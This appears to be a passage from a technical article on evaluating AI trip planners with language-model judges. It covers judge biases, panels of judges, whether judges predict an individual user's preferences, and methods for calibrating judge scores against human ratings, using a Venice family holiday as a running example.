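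Reasoning before the verdict never lowered agreement in these tests, though only Claude Sonnet 4 gained much on MT-Bench. Reasoning also reduced that model's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, but it moved GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26. A developer who adds reasoning to fix one bias should therefore test for the others again. In *MM-JudgeBias*, three Claude models and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite were more reliable with built-in reasoning on. Claude-Opus-4.5's average reliability, for example, rose from 0.815 to 0.858 out of 1.

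Zarei and colleagues had judges reason in writing about each criterion and let them call the summaries equal. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, although either one alone sometimes increased it. Much of the improvement came from judges calling the summaries equal, which they did in both orders in at least half of the comparisons. They consistently picked a winner in only 9% to 29%. The study also had no human ratings, so we can't tell whether the remaining choices were better.

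To control length, the same researchers had a program count the words in each summary and return it to its writer until it was within 10% of the target. The longer summary then won 57% of comparisons, down from 74%. Some of the earlier wins may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. Cutting itineraries to a fixed length could also remove useful details, such as the note about the pushchair ramp, so it is safer to delete empty sentences than to enforce a word count.

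### What averaging removes

Averaging repeated runs removes random variation but leaves any constant error. If a judge's rating is off by a fixed amount b, and also varies randomly with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent runs has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation in a judge's ratings, but it can't remove leniency or a preference for length, markdown or outputs from the judge's own model family. If a judge overrates padded itineraries by half a star and its ratings vary by 0.6 stars, its typical error is 0.78 stars with one run and 0.54 with nine, and no number of runs will bring it below 0.5. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't remove position bias either, but running both orders cancels a constant preference for one slot. Averaging over several wordings of the prompt can reduce the effect of any one of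 them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds more circular preferences than random noise around a single ranking could produce, so some of these also remain after repetition.

A panel of different models can cancel biases that its members don't share. Koyama and colleagues built a weighted panel that reduced self-preference while matching human judgments about as well as before. But panels do little about shared mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

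k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a panel of ten at about 3.5 votes, and finds that changing the model family or the style of prompt doesn't eliminate the shared errors.

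Kohli's panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and 67.5% for the average member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, but a developer with a small set of human ratings may be able to find a single judge that is cheaper and at least as accurate. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset.

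## One user's preferences and a panel's ratings

A judge's rating of a plan can estimate what a particular user wants, what outsiders who have read about that user think the user would want, or what people in general prefer. Researchers often test one of these and draw conclusions about another.

Suppose a planner has two drafts for the Venice family. The late draft runs from ten to five each day, with a long lunch. The early draft starts at eight and gets everyone back to the hotel by two. Eight of ten raters find the late draft more relaxing because they dislike getting up early on holiday. Three travel agents who know only that the family has two children agree. The parent prefers the early draft because the children wake at six anyway and are worn out by three. A judge that picks the late draft agrees with 80% of the panel and all of the agents, but picks the wrong plan for the family.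 The U-Define users who complained that the stars did not match their own judgement may have had the same problem.

What "people in general" prefer also depends on which people are asked. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with the ratings of two panels. The average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowd workers. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's scores did. The experts had also seen one another's scores before a second round of rating, so expertise may not explain the difference between the panels. Still, a developer who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" about Venice should say who those humans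 were, such as travel agents, students or parents of small children.

### What the judge knows about the user

Developers have several ways to tell a judge about a particular person, and each leaves something out:

| What the judge receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The user's stated wishes | Wishes the user takes for granted or discovers only on seeing a plan |
| A profile | The circumstances of this trip, and changes in taste |
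| Past reviews | Preferences about the whole day, such as its pace |
| A past itinerary | Other trips the user would have liked as much |
| A simulated traveller, as in *Trip+* | Anything the developer did not build into the simulation |
| The user's past judgments | Reactions to plans unlike the earlier ones |

Nimasha and colleagues gave their judge a profile and a request, and told it to ignore travel dates, budget and logistics, which other checks covered. This keeps the judge's task clear, but dates can affect how well a plan fits someone's preferences, since a pace that suits a family in April may exhaust them in August.

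Profiles can also be wrong, especially when a language model infers them from past behaviour. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model extract users' traits from real conversations with chatbots. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the 1,225 cases in which annotators were unsure about a trait. In 54%, the model had generalised too far, for example by inferring from one translation request that someone was learning French. In another 16%, it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) identifies outdated interests and missing main interests as other common errors.

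A judge can make mistakes by applying too much of a user's profile, even if the profile is accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that models judged 20% to 40% more traits relevant to a request than people did. A judge might, for example, mark down a restful weekend in Venice for lacking jazz because the parent once asked about a jazz album.

### Reviews in place of the reviewer

To avoid invented travellers, *Personal Travel Solver* (Shao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark, RealTravel, from the Google reviews of 1,155 very active reviewers. For each person, a language model reads 25 of their most substantial reviews and lists what they liked and disliked about each place. It keeps up to five likes and five dislikes and writes a short profile. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, receives the profile and two itineraries, with the pros and cons of each attraction, and picks the itinerary that suits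 the person better.

The prompt for reading the reviews excludes transport, weather and personal scheduling, because these are not features of an attraction. That is reasonable for choosing museums, but it removes most of the evidence about pace. If a reviewer complained that three museums in one day were too many, the complaint would probably never reach the judge.

The planner in the study also used the extracted preferences, giving each attraction 10 points for every liked feature it had and 20 for every disliked feature it lacked. Using the reviews made DeepSeek-V3 prefer the planner's itineraries more often, but this mainly shows that the itineraries followed the extracted preferences. Nobody asked the reviewers whether they would want to take the trips. *TripTailor* gives its judge a real itinerary as a reference, which is closer to an actual choice, although one trip shows only a small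 part of what somebody likes.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation remains essential. They cite *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) in support of their judge, but that paper's results were less encouraging than the citation suggests.

### Judges tested against the person's own answers

Dong and colleagues gave models a description of a real person and two possible answers, and asked which one the person would choose. They compared the model's choice with what the person had actually said. The models also stated how certain they were, from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a choice as confident if it reached a threshold of 80. GPT-4, the best model on average, had these results:

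| Task | Correct, all cases | Correct when confident | Share of cases with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Reddit posts to personal traits | 94.6% | 94.2% | 46% |
| Preferred chatbot replies | 72.8% | 90.8% | 12% |
| Answers to opinion surveys | 63.5% | 80.4% | 16% |
| Reactions to upsetting news | 59.1% | 100% (4 cases) | under 1% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The Reddit task was easy because one answer plainly matched the description. On the chatbot and survey tasks, GPT-4's stated certainty helped predict whether it was right, but GPT-4 was confident in only about one case in seven. GPT-3.5's stated certainty did not help on the surveys, where the model was right 57% of the time when confident and 58% when not. A planner could let a judge like GPT-4 choose between drafts when the judge is confident, but it would have to ask the parent in most cases.

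Some of this accuracy had little to do with the person. When Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the least informative item from each description, it still picked the preferred chatbot reply about 73% of the time, the same as with the full description. It was probably choosing the reply that most people would like. On the surveys, though, the full description raised accuracy from 59% to 63%.

On 300 survey questions, the majority vote of three crowd workers matched the respondent's own answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. A judge that agreed perfectly with those crowd workers would therefore have been wrong about the respondent more than a third of the time. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared outsiders' labels with writers' own accounts of their emotions. Language models did better than human outsiders in nearly every comparison,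 but neither identified the writers' feelings reliably.

It is still unclear whether newer models can predict an individual user's preferences. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that adapts its reports to the user's own papers. In tests with simulated users, judges preferred its personalised suggestions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, but the five real users in a pilot study liked the two kinds about equally. The researchers then interviewed 21 users, who were satisfied with 73% of the output but found nine kinds of fault that the automatic measures had missed, such as overstating the user's expertise. Language-model judges never predicted these users' satisfaction better than a rule that always gave the most common answer.

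Judges may be rewarding the appearance of personalisation. In *APM* (2026), researchers told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. Its personalisation score from the judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose by 369%. An itinerary that begins "Since your family loves slow mornings" could get a higher score for the same reason. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, human annotators found personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model judges widely rated them as better. But the conversations came from existing datasets, so the annotators, like the judges, were not the users themselves.

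Model judges can be unreliable even when they have a user's full history, as *PersEvalBench* (2026) found when it tested five of them in 403 scenarios. When an answer used the history too little, the judges often marked it as faulty but classified the fault as overuse. Humans did substantially better.

Judges do far better when somebody has written down what the user wants. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge with a rubric for the particular user agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair were easy to tell apart, since the annotators' average scores were 0.97 for the better answer and 0.12 for the worse one. But the result suggests that working out what the parent means by "relaxing" is harder than checking a plan against a list of what the parent wants.

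### Learning from a person's past judgments

Another approach is to show the judge how the user rated earlier examples. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose "neutral". The annotators later watched replays of their own work and explained their decisions. The researchers put up to eight of a person's judgments in the prompt and tested the model on that person's other judgments.

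With eight examples and their explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. Examples from the person being predicted worked better than examples from someone else, by about three to four points on average across models and prompts. But the method did not significantly beat always predicting each person's most common answer. Adding records of where people clicked and what they opened often made the predictions worse.

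People whose views differed most from the majority were the hardest to predict. A parent with unusual ideas about relaxation may therefore get the least help from a personalised judge, despite needing it most. He and colleagues did not ask anyone to repeat a judgment, so it is unclear how accurate even the best possible judge could have been.

### Requests scored by the people who wrote them

Yang, Xue and Chen (2026), in *ChatPlanner*, used a simple design that other planning researchers could copy. Twelve people each wrote ten requests for public transport journeys, 120 in all. They learned only afterwards that the study was about accessibility, crowding, safety and sightseeing, and then scored how much each of these mattered in each request, from 0 to 1. This order kept the study's categories from influencing the wording of the requests, and the scores came from the people who knew what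 they had meant.

A small model, Llama-3-8B, missed the writers' scores by 0.41 on average, which is a large error on a scale of 0 to 1. Extra training and five similar examples in the prompt reduced the error to 0.098. With these changes, the model also correctly identified which of the four preferences were important in 72.5% of requests, compared with 24.2% for a program that looked for keywords. A request can imply a preference without mentioning it, as "I am traveling with my grandmother" implies a concern for safety.

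Three outside annotators scored the same requests, and the intraclass correlation among the four sets of scores was between 0.75 and 0.81. Agreement was much better than outsiders achieved on the opinion surveys, but the task was easier. Everyone used the same rubric and the same scored examples, and they judged what a request expressed rather than which plan its writer would enjoy. Half of the pairs of raters also consisted of two outsiders, so the correlation does not separately measure how well outsiders matched the writers.

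Twelve people are too few to represent travellers in general. The published 95% interval for the error, 0.090 to 0.109, assumes the requests are independent, although each person wrote ten. If the errors on one person's requests had a correlation of 0.2, the 120 requests would provide only as much information as 120 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 43 independent ones.

Participants also chose their favourite routes for 78 of the journeys. In 68% of cases, ChatPlanner had found the favourite and a standard route planner had not. But ChatPlanner offers many more routes, so even random choices would usually have favoured it. In a separate test of 30 journeys, it found about 17 routes per journey, while the standard planner found fewer than two. The study shows that a model can identify a preference in a request, but not that it can tell which plan satisfies the person, because no model rated the routes.

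### What an average removes

A person's rating of a plan can be divided into three parts:

rating = q + t + e,

where q is the plan's general appeal, t is the difference due to this person's taste, and e is random error. Averaging over a large panel leaves q and removes both t and e. A developer who wants to know which planner is better overall can do without t. For a family choosing a holiday, t may decide which plan is right.

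*Puda* (2026) describes a system for sharing personal data with AI assistants. Eight people rated how well the system's output matched a user's preferences. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 for single raters and 0.88 for the average of all eight. The higher figure means that another eight people would produce a similar average, not that the eight agreed with each other. Even the average of an unlimited panel would correlate at only about √0.47 = 0.69 with one person's ratings. Researchers would have to ask people to rate the same plans twice to find out how much of the remaining difference is taste and how much is error.

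Pooling ratings can also flatter a judge when the raters disagree, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds for judges of computer-code summaries.

### Predicting the spread of ratings

Suppose raters score a draft plan for a Venice trip on how relaxing it is, and half give it five stars while half give it two. Its average is 3.5, which a draft that everyone finds fairly relaxing could also get. A judge that predicts the whole distribution of ratings can tell the two drafts apart.

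Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, train a judge to do this. They begin with the probabilities that a model assigns to each rating and add a small correction to its activations at one layer. The training adjusts this correction until the probabilities are close to the shares of people who gave each rating. For star ratings, the method learns from individual raters, using a penalty called the ranked probability score:

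penalty = Σ (F(k) − I(y ≤ k))², summed over k from 1 to 4,

where F(k) is the predicted probability of k stars or fewer, y is one rater's rating, and I(y ≤ k) is 1 if y is at most k and 0 otherwise. For the divided draft, a judge that gives two stars and five stars a probability of 0.5 each has an average penalty of 0.75. A judge that is certain of three stars has an average penalty of 1.5, so the training rewards an honest forecast of disagreement.

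Across 14 benchmarks, none of which involved plans, the method reduced the average distance between the predicted and human distributions from 0.565 to 0.352 for Qwen2.5-7B. On this measure, 0 means the distributions are identical and 0.83 means they do not overlap. The rank correlation with average human scores rose from 0.449 to 0.579, so predicting the spread did not make the model worse at predicting the average.

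A judge trained to predict the distribution of human ratings needs several ratings of each training example, and a few raters give only a rough estimate of that distribution. With three raters, the share who choose a given rating can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) addresses this by training the judge to fit a range of distributions close to the one observed.

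A forecast that 40% of travellers would find a draft rushed does not show whether the Venice family would. The split could also come from rating indeterminacy, where most raters find both answers reasonable. But the planner can use the forecast to decide when to ask. It can offer a draft without asking if nearly everyone would like it, and ask the parent about early starts if opinions would be divided.

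### When a panel is the better guide

Panel ratings are cheaper because one set can serve every customer, including those with no history, while personal ratings take up each new family's time. A panel's average is also steadier than one person's rating, as the *Puda* figures show. It works well for faults that almost everyone dislikes, such as a day without lunch or a hotel an hour from the sights.

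Shared preferences can also predict an individual's choices better than a personalised judge does. In He and colleagues' data, where three annotators reached a majority, people's own judgments matched it about 80% of the time on harmlessness and 77% on helpfulness. The personalised judge that He and colleagues recommended matched people's judgments only 58% and 56% of the time. The comparison favours the majority, which includes the person's own vote and requires people to rate every item. Even so, a developer with a limited budget might do better to predict the panel's view well than to guess each user's taste from a profile with little information.

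## Fitting a judge to human ratings

A developer who has collected human ratings can use them both to test a judge and to improve it. Calibration means adjusting a judge, or the figures computed from its scores, to match human ratings. Some methods change the judge's input, some convert its scores afterwards, and some retrain the judge itself.

### Collecting, splitting and testing

The procedure is much the same for every method. The developer has people rate a sample of plans, sets part of the sample aside, adjusts the judge on the rest, and then measures agreement on the part set aside. An MLOps Community article about Booking.com's judges describes a similar process, which always starts with labels from a trusted source such as human experts. A judge there goes into use only once it reproduces those labels accurately enough.

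The split matters because a developer can make almost any judge match the ratings of plans the developer has already seen. Someone with 100 rated Venice itineraries could keep adding rules to the prompt until the judge agreed with the raters on 90 of them, yet find that it did no better than before on new ones. A developer who compares ten versions of the prompt needs a third, separate part of the sample for choosing between them, because the best version's score on the plans used to choose it will be partly luck.

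All drafts for the same request should also go into the same part of the data. *TripScore* split its expert comparisons pair by pair, so the same itinerary could appear in both a fitting pair and a test pair. That probably did little harm with only 13 numbers to fit, but a larger model could memorise the itinerary.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the rubric | Plans on which the judge and the raters disagreed | The judge's instructions |
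| Adding rated examples | Plans with human ratings and reasons | The prompt for each new plan |
| Fitting a curve or regression | Judge scores and human scores for the same plans | The score, after the judge has given it |
| Learning weights | Separate scores on several criteria, with human choices | How the scores combine |
| Fine-tuning | Usually hundreds or thousands of rated plans | The judge model itself |

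### Changing what the judge reads

To revise a rubric, the developer looks for patterns in the cases where the judge and the human raters disagree. Suppose the judge keeps approving plans for a day in Venice in which the only rest is time spent queuing for a water bus. The developer adds a line to the rubric saying that queuing doesn't count as rest, then runs the judge again.

*Dr-CiK* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting with online research, used this method for judges that filter automatically generated test tasks. Seven reviewers checked 12 tasks at four stages of generation, and the researchers rewrote each judge's prompt until the judge was at least as strict as the human majority. The reviewers made 79 judgments of whole stages. If these covered all 48 combinations of task and stage, each combination received fewer than two judgments on average, so the "majority" was often one or two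 people.

Strictness was a sensible goal there because a rejected task only required another attempt, but it would be a poor goal for a trip planner. A judge can be at least as strict as any human by rejecting everything, as GPT-5.4 did with the strict prompt in *SoundnessBench*. A developer revising a rubric for itineraries should count the good plans that the judge rejects as well as the bad ones it passes.

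Adding rated examples to the prompt avoids the need to describe the pattern in words. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a judge that rates chatbot replies using a bank of 36 examples, one for each combination of three chatbot personas, four subjects and three stages of a conversation. For each new reply, the system picked the three best-matching examples and put them in the prompt, each with five people's ratings and written reasons. The researchers then tested the judge on replies outside the bank.

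Showing the judge all five ratings reveals where people disagree, which an average would hide. For a new plan for the Venice family, a travel version might retrieve three rated city breaks for families with small children. The method helps less if nothing in the bank resembles the new plan. The judge may also copy the tastes of the few people who rated the examples, and in *TASTE* the same kind of examples helped some models and hurt others.

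### Rescaling the judge's scores

A developer who can't change the judge can still convert its scores to the human scale by fitting a curve to plans that have both judge and human scores. Most such curves are monotone, so raising the judge score never lowers the converted score.

Suppose a lenient judge scores five Venice plans, and the developer converts each score by doubling it and subtracting five:

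| Plan | Human score | Judge's score | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4.5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4.0 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Spearman rank correlation | | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The conversion removes the leniency and more than halves the error, but the judge still ranks C above D, although people prefer D. No increasing curve g can fix this, because g(4.5) is always greater than g(4.0). Isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls, would give C and D 3.5 each. A flat stretch in the curve can turn a wrong order into a tie but not into the right order, and elsewhere it may tie two plans that the judge had ranked correctly.

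Temperature scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for overconfident judges, has the same limit. It divides the raw number behind a yes/no probability by a constant T, chosen on rated examples. With T = 2, a judge's 88% confidence that one plan is relaxing drops to 73%, and its 73% confidence that another is relaxing drops to 62%. The probabilities may now match how often people agree, but the first plan still ranks higher.

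Rescaling a judge's scores achieves little when the judge ranks items poorly, as two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) show. On average, LLaMA-3-8B scored 23.0 points above human raters and Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 points above. Subtracting those amounts would remove the leniency, but the judges' Pearson correlations with the human scores were only 0.275 and 0.340. After the best linear rescaling, a judge's typical error is √(1 − r²) times the error from giving every item the average human score. This factor is 0.96 for LLaMA and 0.94 for Qwen, so the corrected judges would reduce that error by only 4% and 6%.

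Rescaling is more useful when the judge already ranks well. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scores each correlated above 0.9 with human scores on retail conversations, and concluded that a simple linear correction for each criterion was well supported there. But for some criteria, the right correction depended on which annotator's ratings the researchers used. If two travel agents disagree about what counts as a relaxed trip, a correction fitted to one agent's ratings will be wrong for the other's.

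### Corrections that use more than the score

A correction can improve the ranking only if it uses information that the score leaves out. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that each answer has an underlying human score and that the judge's score differs from it in ways that depend on measurable features, which could include length. Suppose the judge gives a padded itinerary 4.5 stars and a plain one 4.3, and comparison with human ratings shows that it adds 0.4 for padding. Correcting for this lowers the padded itinerary to 4.1, below the plain one. The correction can only cover features that the developer thought to measure.

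*Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a framework that models each score as depending partly on whether a person or a language model gave it. This lets a developer estimate a judge's bias while answering the evaluation's original question.

Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, use the judge's written explanation instead. A language model reads an answer, explains its view and gives a score b. The system turns the explanation into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text, and a regression predicts the human score:

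predicted score = θ · (embedding, b) + c,

where θ is a list of weights and c is a constant, both learned from human scores. The judge itself stays unchanged. If the explanation mentions a "tight connection" and people tend to mark such plans down, the regression can lower the score even though the judge gave four stars.

One test used summaries that people had rated from one to seven. With 859 rated examples, the regression cut the average squared error of the Prometheus judge from 6.35 to 2.63. But Kendall's tau fell from 0.272 to 0.214, so the new scores ranked the summaries less like people did.

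Most of the drop in error probably came from correcting the general level of the scores. No predictor with correlation r can have a squared error below (1 − r²) times the variance of the human scores. The regression had a correlation of 0.323 and an error of 2.63, so that variance was at most 2.63 / (1 − 0.323²) ≈ 2.93. Giving every summary the average human score would therefore have reduced the error to about 2.93 or less, achieving over 90% of the improvement. A straight line fitted to Prometheus's scores, which had a correlation of 0.317, would have reached about 2.64, so the explanations evidently added almost nothing on this dataset.

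They helped more on HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot answers rated for helpfulness, where tau rose from 0.134 to 0.187, though both values are low. The method also had lower squared error than the original judges with as few as 86 rated summaries, but much of that gain comes from knowing the average human score. A developer with a small sample should compare any regression with those two simple baselines, the average human score and a straight line, before attributing its accuracy to an understanding of the plans.

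### Thirteen weights for a travel plan

When a judge or a set of rules scores several criteria separately, human ratings can determine the weight of each criterion. *TripScore* fits 13 weights to the travel experts' majority choices between pairs of feasible itineraries. Seven weights are for general quality, four are for the user's preferences, and two multiply the resulting averages.

They used a grid search, which tries combinations of weights from short lists of values and keeps the one that matches the most expert choices. For example, each quality weight could be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.7. The lists for all the weights give about 133 million combinations, but many are equivalent because the weights within each group are divided by their sum.

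The researchers compared the result with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to learn scores from pairwise choices. It assumes that the probability of preferring plan A to plan B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)).

If the scores are equal, each plan has a 50% chance of winning, and if A leads by half a point, its chance rises to 62%. The fitting method chooses the weights that make the experts' choices most probable. It therefore penalises a confident mistake more than a narrow one, whereas the grid search counts every mistake equally.

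The grid search agreed with the experts on 60.29% of pairs and the Bradley-Terry model on 58.20%. In a test set of roughly 213 pairs, the difference is four or five pairs, too few to show that one method is better. The paper reports a p-value of 0.003 alongside the comparison, but a lead of five pairs couldn't produce a value that low. The average accuracy of 61.75% is more convincing, because the researchers got it by repeating the search on different parts of the data and testing each set of weights on the remainder. Searching so many combinations evidently didn't cause serious overfitting.

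The researchers also value the grid search because anyone can read the weights. The density of the schedule and the grouping of nearby attractions each received 0.7, the highest value available, so each makes up a quarter of the quality score. Coverage of famous sights received 0.1, the lowest, but travellers may still care about it. If nearly every itinerary for Venice includes St Mark's Basilica, that criterion can't help predict which of two itineraries an expert will choose, even if the expert would dislike an itinerary that left the basilica out.

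The same caution applies to the most surprising weight. For requests that gave only a destination and a length of stay, the multiplier on the user's preferences was 0.1, again the lowest value searched, while the multiplier on general quality was 1.0. A plan that meets all the preferences therefore scores only 0.1 more than a plan that meets none, while raising the schedule-density rating from half marks to full marks adds 0.125. For a family that had chosen "relaxed", a packed itinerary could outscore a gentle one just by doing slightly better on a general criterion.

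However, the researchers drew the preferences for budget, pace, physical effort and attractions from a fixed list and attached them to the requests. The experts may have paid little attention to preferences that no customer had expressed. Both itineraries in most pairs may also have met the preferences about equally well, or the rules may have measured them badly. Any of these could explain the weight, so it is not evidence that stated preferences hardly matter to travellers.

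For requests that users typed themselves, the multiplier was 1.4, which makes fulfilling the request worth more than all seven quality criteria together. Because 1.4 was the highest value searched, the best value could be higher. The researchers also extended the range down to 0.05 and found no significant improvement.

They also checked whether the results depended on the exact multipliers by changing the pair from 1.0 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.05, 1.5 and 0.15, and 2.0 and 0.2. Accuracy hardly changed, but this part of the check could not have failed. Every feasible plan gets the same two points from the feasibility gate, so scaling both multipliers by the same factor leaves the order of those plans unchanged. Changing one multiplier while keeping the other fixed would have been more informative.

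To fit a meaningful weight for pace, a developer needs pairs of plans that differ in pace, and choices between them by people who asked for a particular pace. The developer can also reasonably set a minimum weight by hand, because a planner should respect a family's explicit wish even if a panel wouldn't have noticed it.

Learned weights don't make scores comparable between requests. A relaxing weekend in Venice is harder to plan for August than for November, so three stars could be a good result for August but a poor one for November. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) addresses a similar problem for search results by using item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a question's difficulty from the ability of the person answering it.

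### Fine-tuning the judge

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on rated examples, so the judge learns to score as people did. It can pick up patterns that no rubric mentions, and it can improve the ranking. Sahoo and colleagues compared fine-tuning with their regressions, using the same training examples for both. For Prometheus on HelpSteer2, fine-tuning raised exact agreement with the human rating from 35.5% to 43.7% and doubled Kendall's tau, from 0.134 to 0.271. For Llama-3.1-8B, exact agreement rose from 30.3% to 39.7% but tau fell from 0.160 to 0.138, so more exact matches don't guarantee a better ranking.

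They also tested both methods on pairs of answers. Their version for pairs has the judge score each answer separately, then feeds the two scores and the difference between the two explanations into a Bradley-Terry model:

| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | Offset Bias | Nectar |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, scoring answers separately | 61.5% | 64.2% |
| Unchanged, comparing the two directly | 53.1% | 71.0% |
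| With the fitted Bradley-Terry model | 80.0% | 63.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 72.3% | 77.0% |

In Offset Bias, one answer in each pair contains a deliberate error, and the fitted model found it more often than the fine-tuned judge did. In Nectar, the fitted model was less accurate than the unchanged judge comparing answers directly. The Nectar labels come from GPT-4, so neither dataset shows how well the methods predict what people prefer. The results do show that the better method can change with the task, which is a reason to test both methods on held-out plans.

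The regressions took about a tenth of the training time or less, and they don't require access to the judge's weights. The published version of the paper, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), describes them as competitive with TRACT, a fine-tuning method designed for numerical scores. For a developer with a few hundred rated itineraries and a commercial judge, a regression is more practical to start with. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a company that collects thousands of ratings and runs its own model, but the company has to repeat the training whenever it switches models.

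### A second judge instead of human ratings

*GroupTravelBench* has a step that its researchers call calibration, but it uses no human ratings. After the first judge has rated a group-planning conversation on five dimensions, a second language model reviews its reasoning and gives the review a score m from one to five. The final score is

S = 100 × (average of (r_d − 1)/4 over the five dimensions) × m/5,

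where r_d is the first judge's rating on dimension *d*. Ratings of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 give 75 points if the second model is fully satisfied, and 60 if it gives the reasoning four out of five.

Since m/5 is never more than one, the second model can lower the score but never raise it. This may help if the first judge is too lenient. But if the first judge wrongly gave a restful plan two stars and the second model detected the mistake, the multiplier would push the score even further from the right answer.

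The step changed very little. Cheng and colleagues report that 98.4% of 15,596 reviews received five out of five, and the average multiplier was 0.996. They take this to mean that the first judge's reasoning was nearly always sound. It could equally mean that the two models miss the same errors, as the panels of judges in Kohli's study did. Cheng and colleagues collected human ratings for 100 conversations but used them only to check the judge. They could have fitted a correction to some of these ratings and tested it on the rest.

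### When the model or the plans change

A correction applies only to the judge, prompt and kind of plan it was fitted to. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), agreement with experts varied widely when only the model changed. Eight finance experts graded AI-written investment reports, and three judges graded the same reports with the same guidance. On the reports from OpenAI's system, GPT-5 matched the experts' grading for 75% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 45% and Claude Sonnet 4 for 30%. The test was small and preliminary, so the figures are uncertain, but a correction fitted to one of these judges would be unsafe to use on another.

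Sood (2026) warns in *From Scores to Signs* that numerical scales can also drift between prompts and subject areas. The researchers who tested judges of voice agents likewise recommend calibrating separately for each subject area and each criterion. A correction fitted to two-day city breaks may be wrong for hiking holidays, where six hours on foot could be what the family wants.

A developer can detect changes in the judge by keeping a fixed set of human-rated plans and running the judge on it after every update. If the scores change, the old correction no longer applies, but the developer can fit a new one to the same ratings. A new kind of plan takes more work, because the developer has to collect new human ratings to find out whether the old correction still works.

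## Correcting judge scores with a small human-rated sample

A developer comparing trip planners may need only one figure per planner from a judge, such as the share of itineraries with a relaxed pace. If the judge is biased, a small set of human ratings can correct its estimate of that share without changing the judge or its individual scores. Human ratings can also help the developer decide which verdicts to accept and which plans to show to a person.

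### Correcting a biased pass rate

In the earlier example of 100 Venice itineraries, the judge passed 75 of the 80 that the human rater passed, so its sensitivity (the share of good plans it passes) is 0.9375. It failed 5 of the 20 that the rater failed, so its specificity (the share of bad plans it fails) is 0.25.

Suppose the developer runs this judge on thousands of new itineraries that nobody has rated, and a share θ of them are truly relaxed. The judge passes most of the relaxed ones but also lets through many rushed ones, so its pass rate is

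p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the judge passes 90% of the new itineraries, the corrected rate is (0.90 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.1875 = 80%. If it passes 93%, the corrected rate is 96%. Dividing by 0.1875 multiplies any error in the observed rate by about 5.3. The multiplier is this large because the judge passes 75% of rushed itineraries and 94% of relaxed ones, so its pass rate can only vary between those two figures.

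The sensitivity and specificity are also uncertain, because they come from a small sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that takes this into account. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

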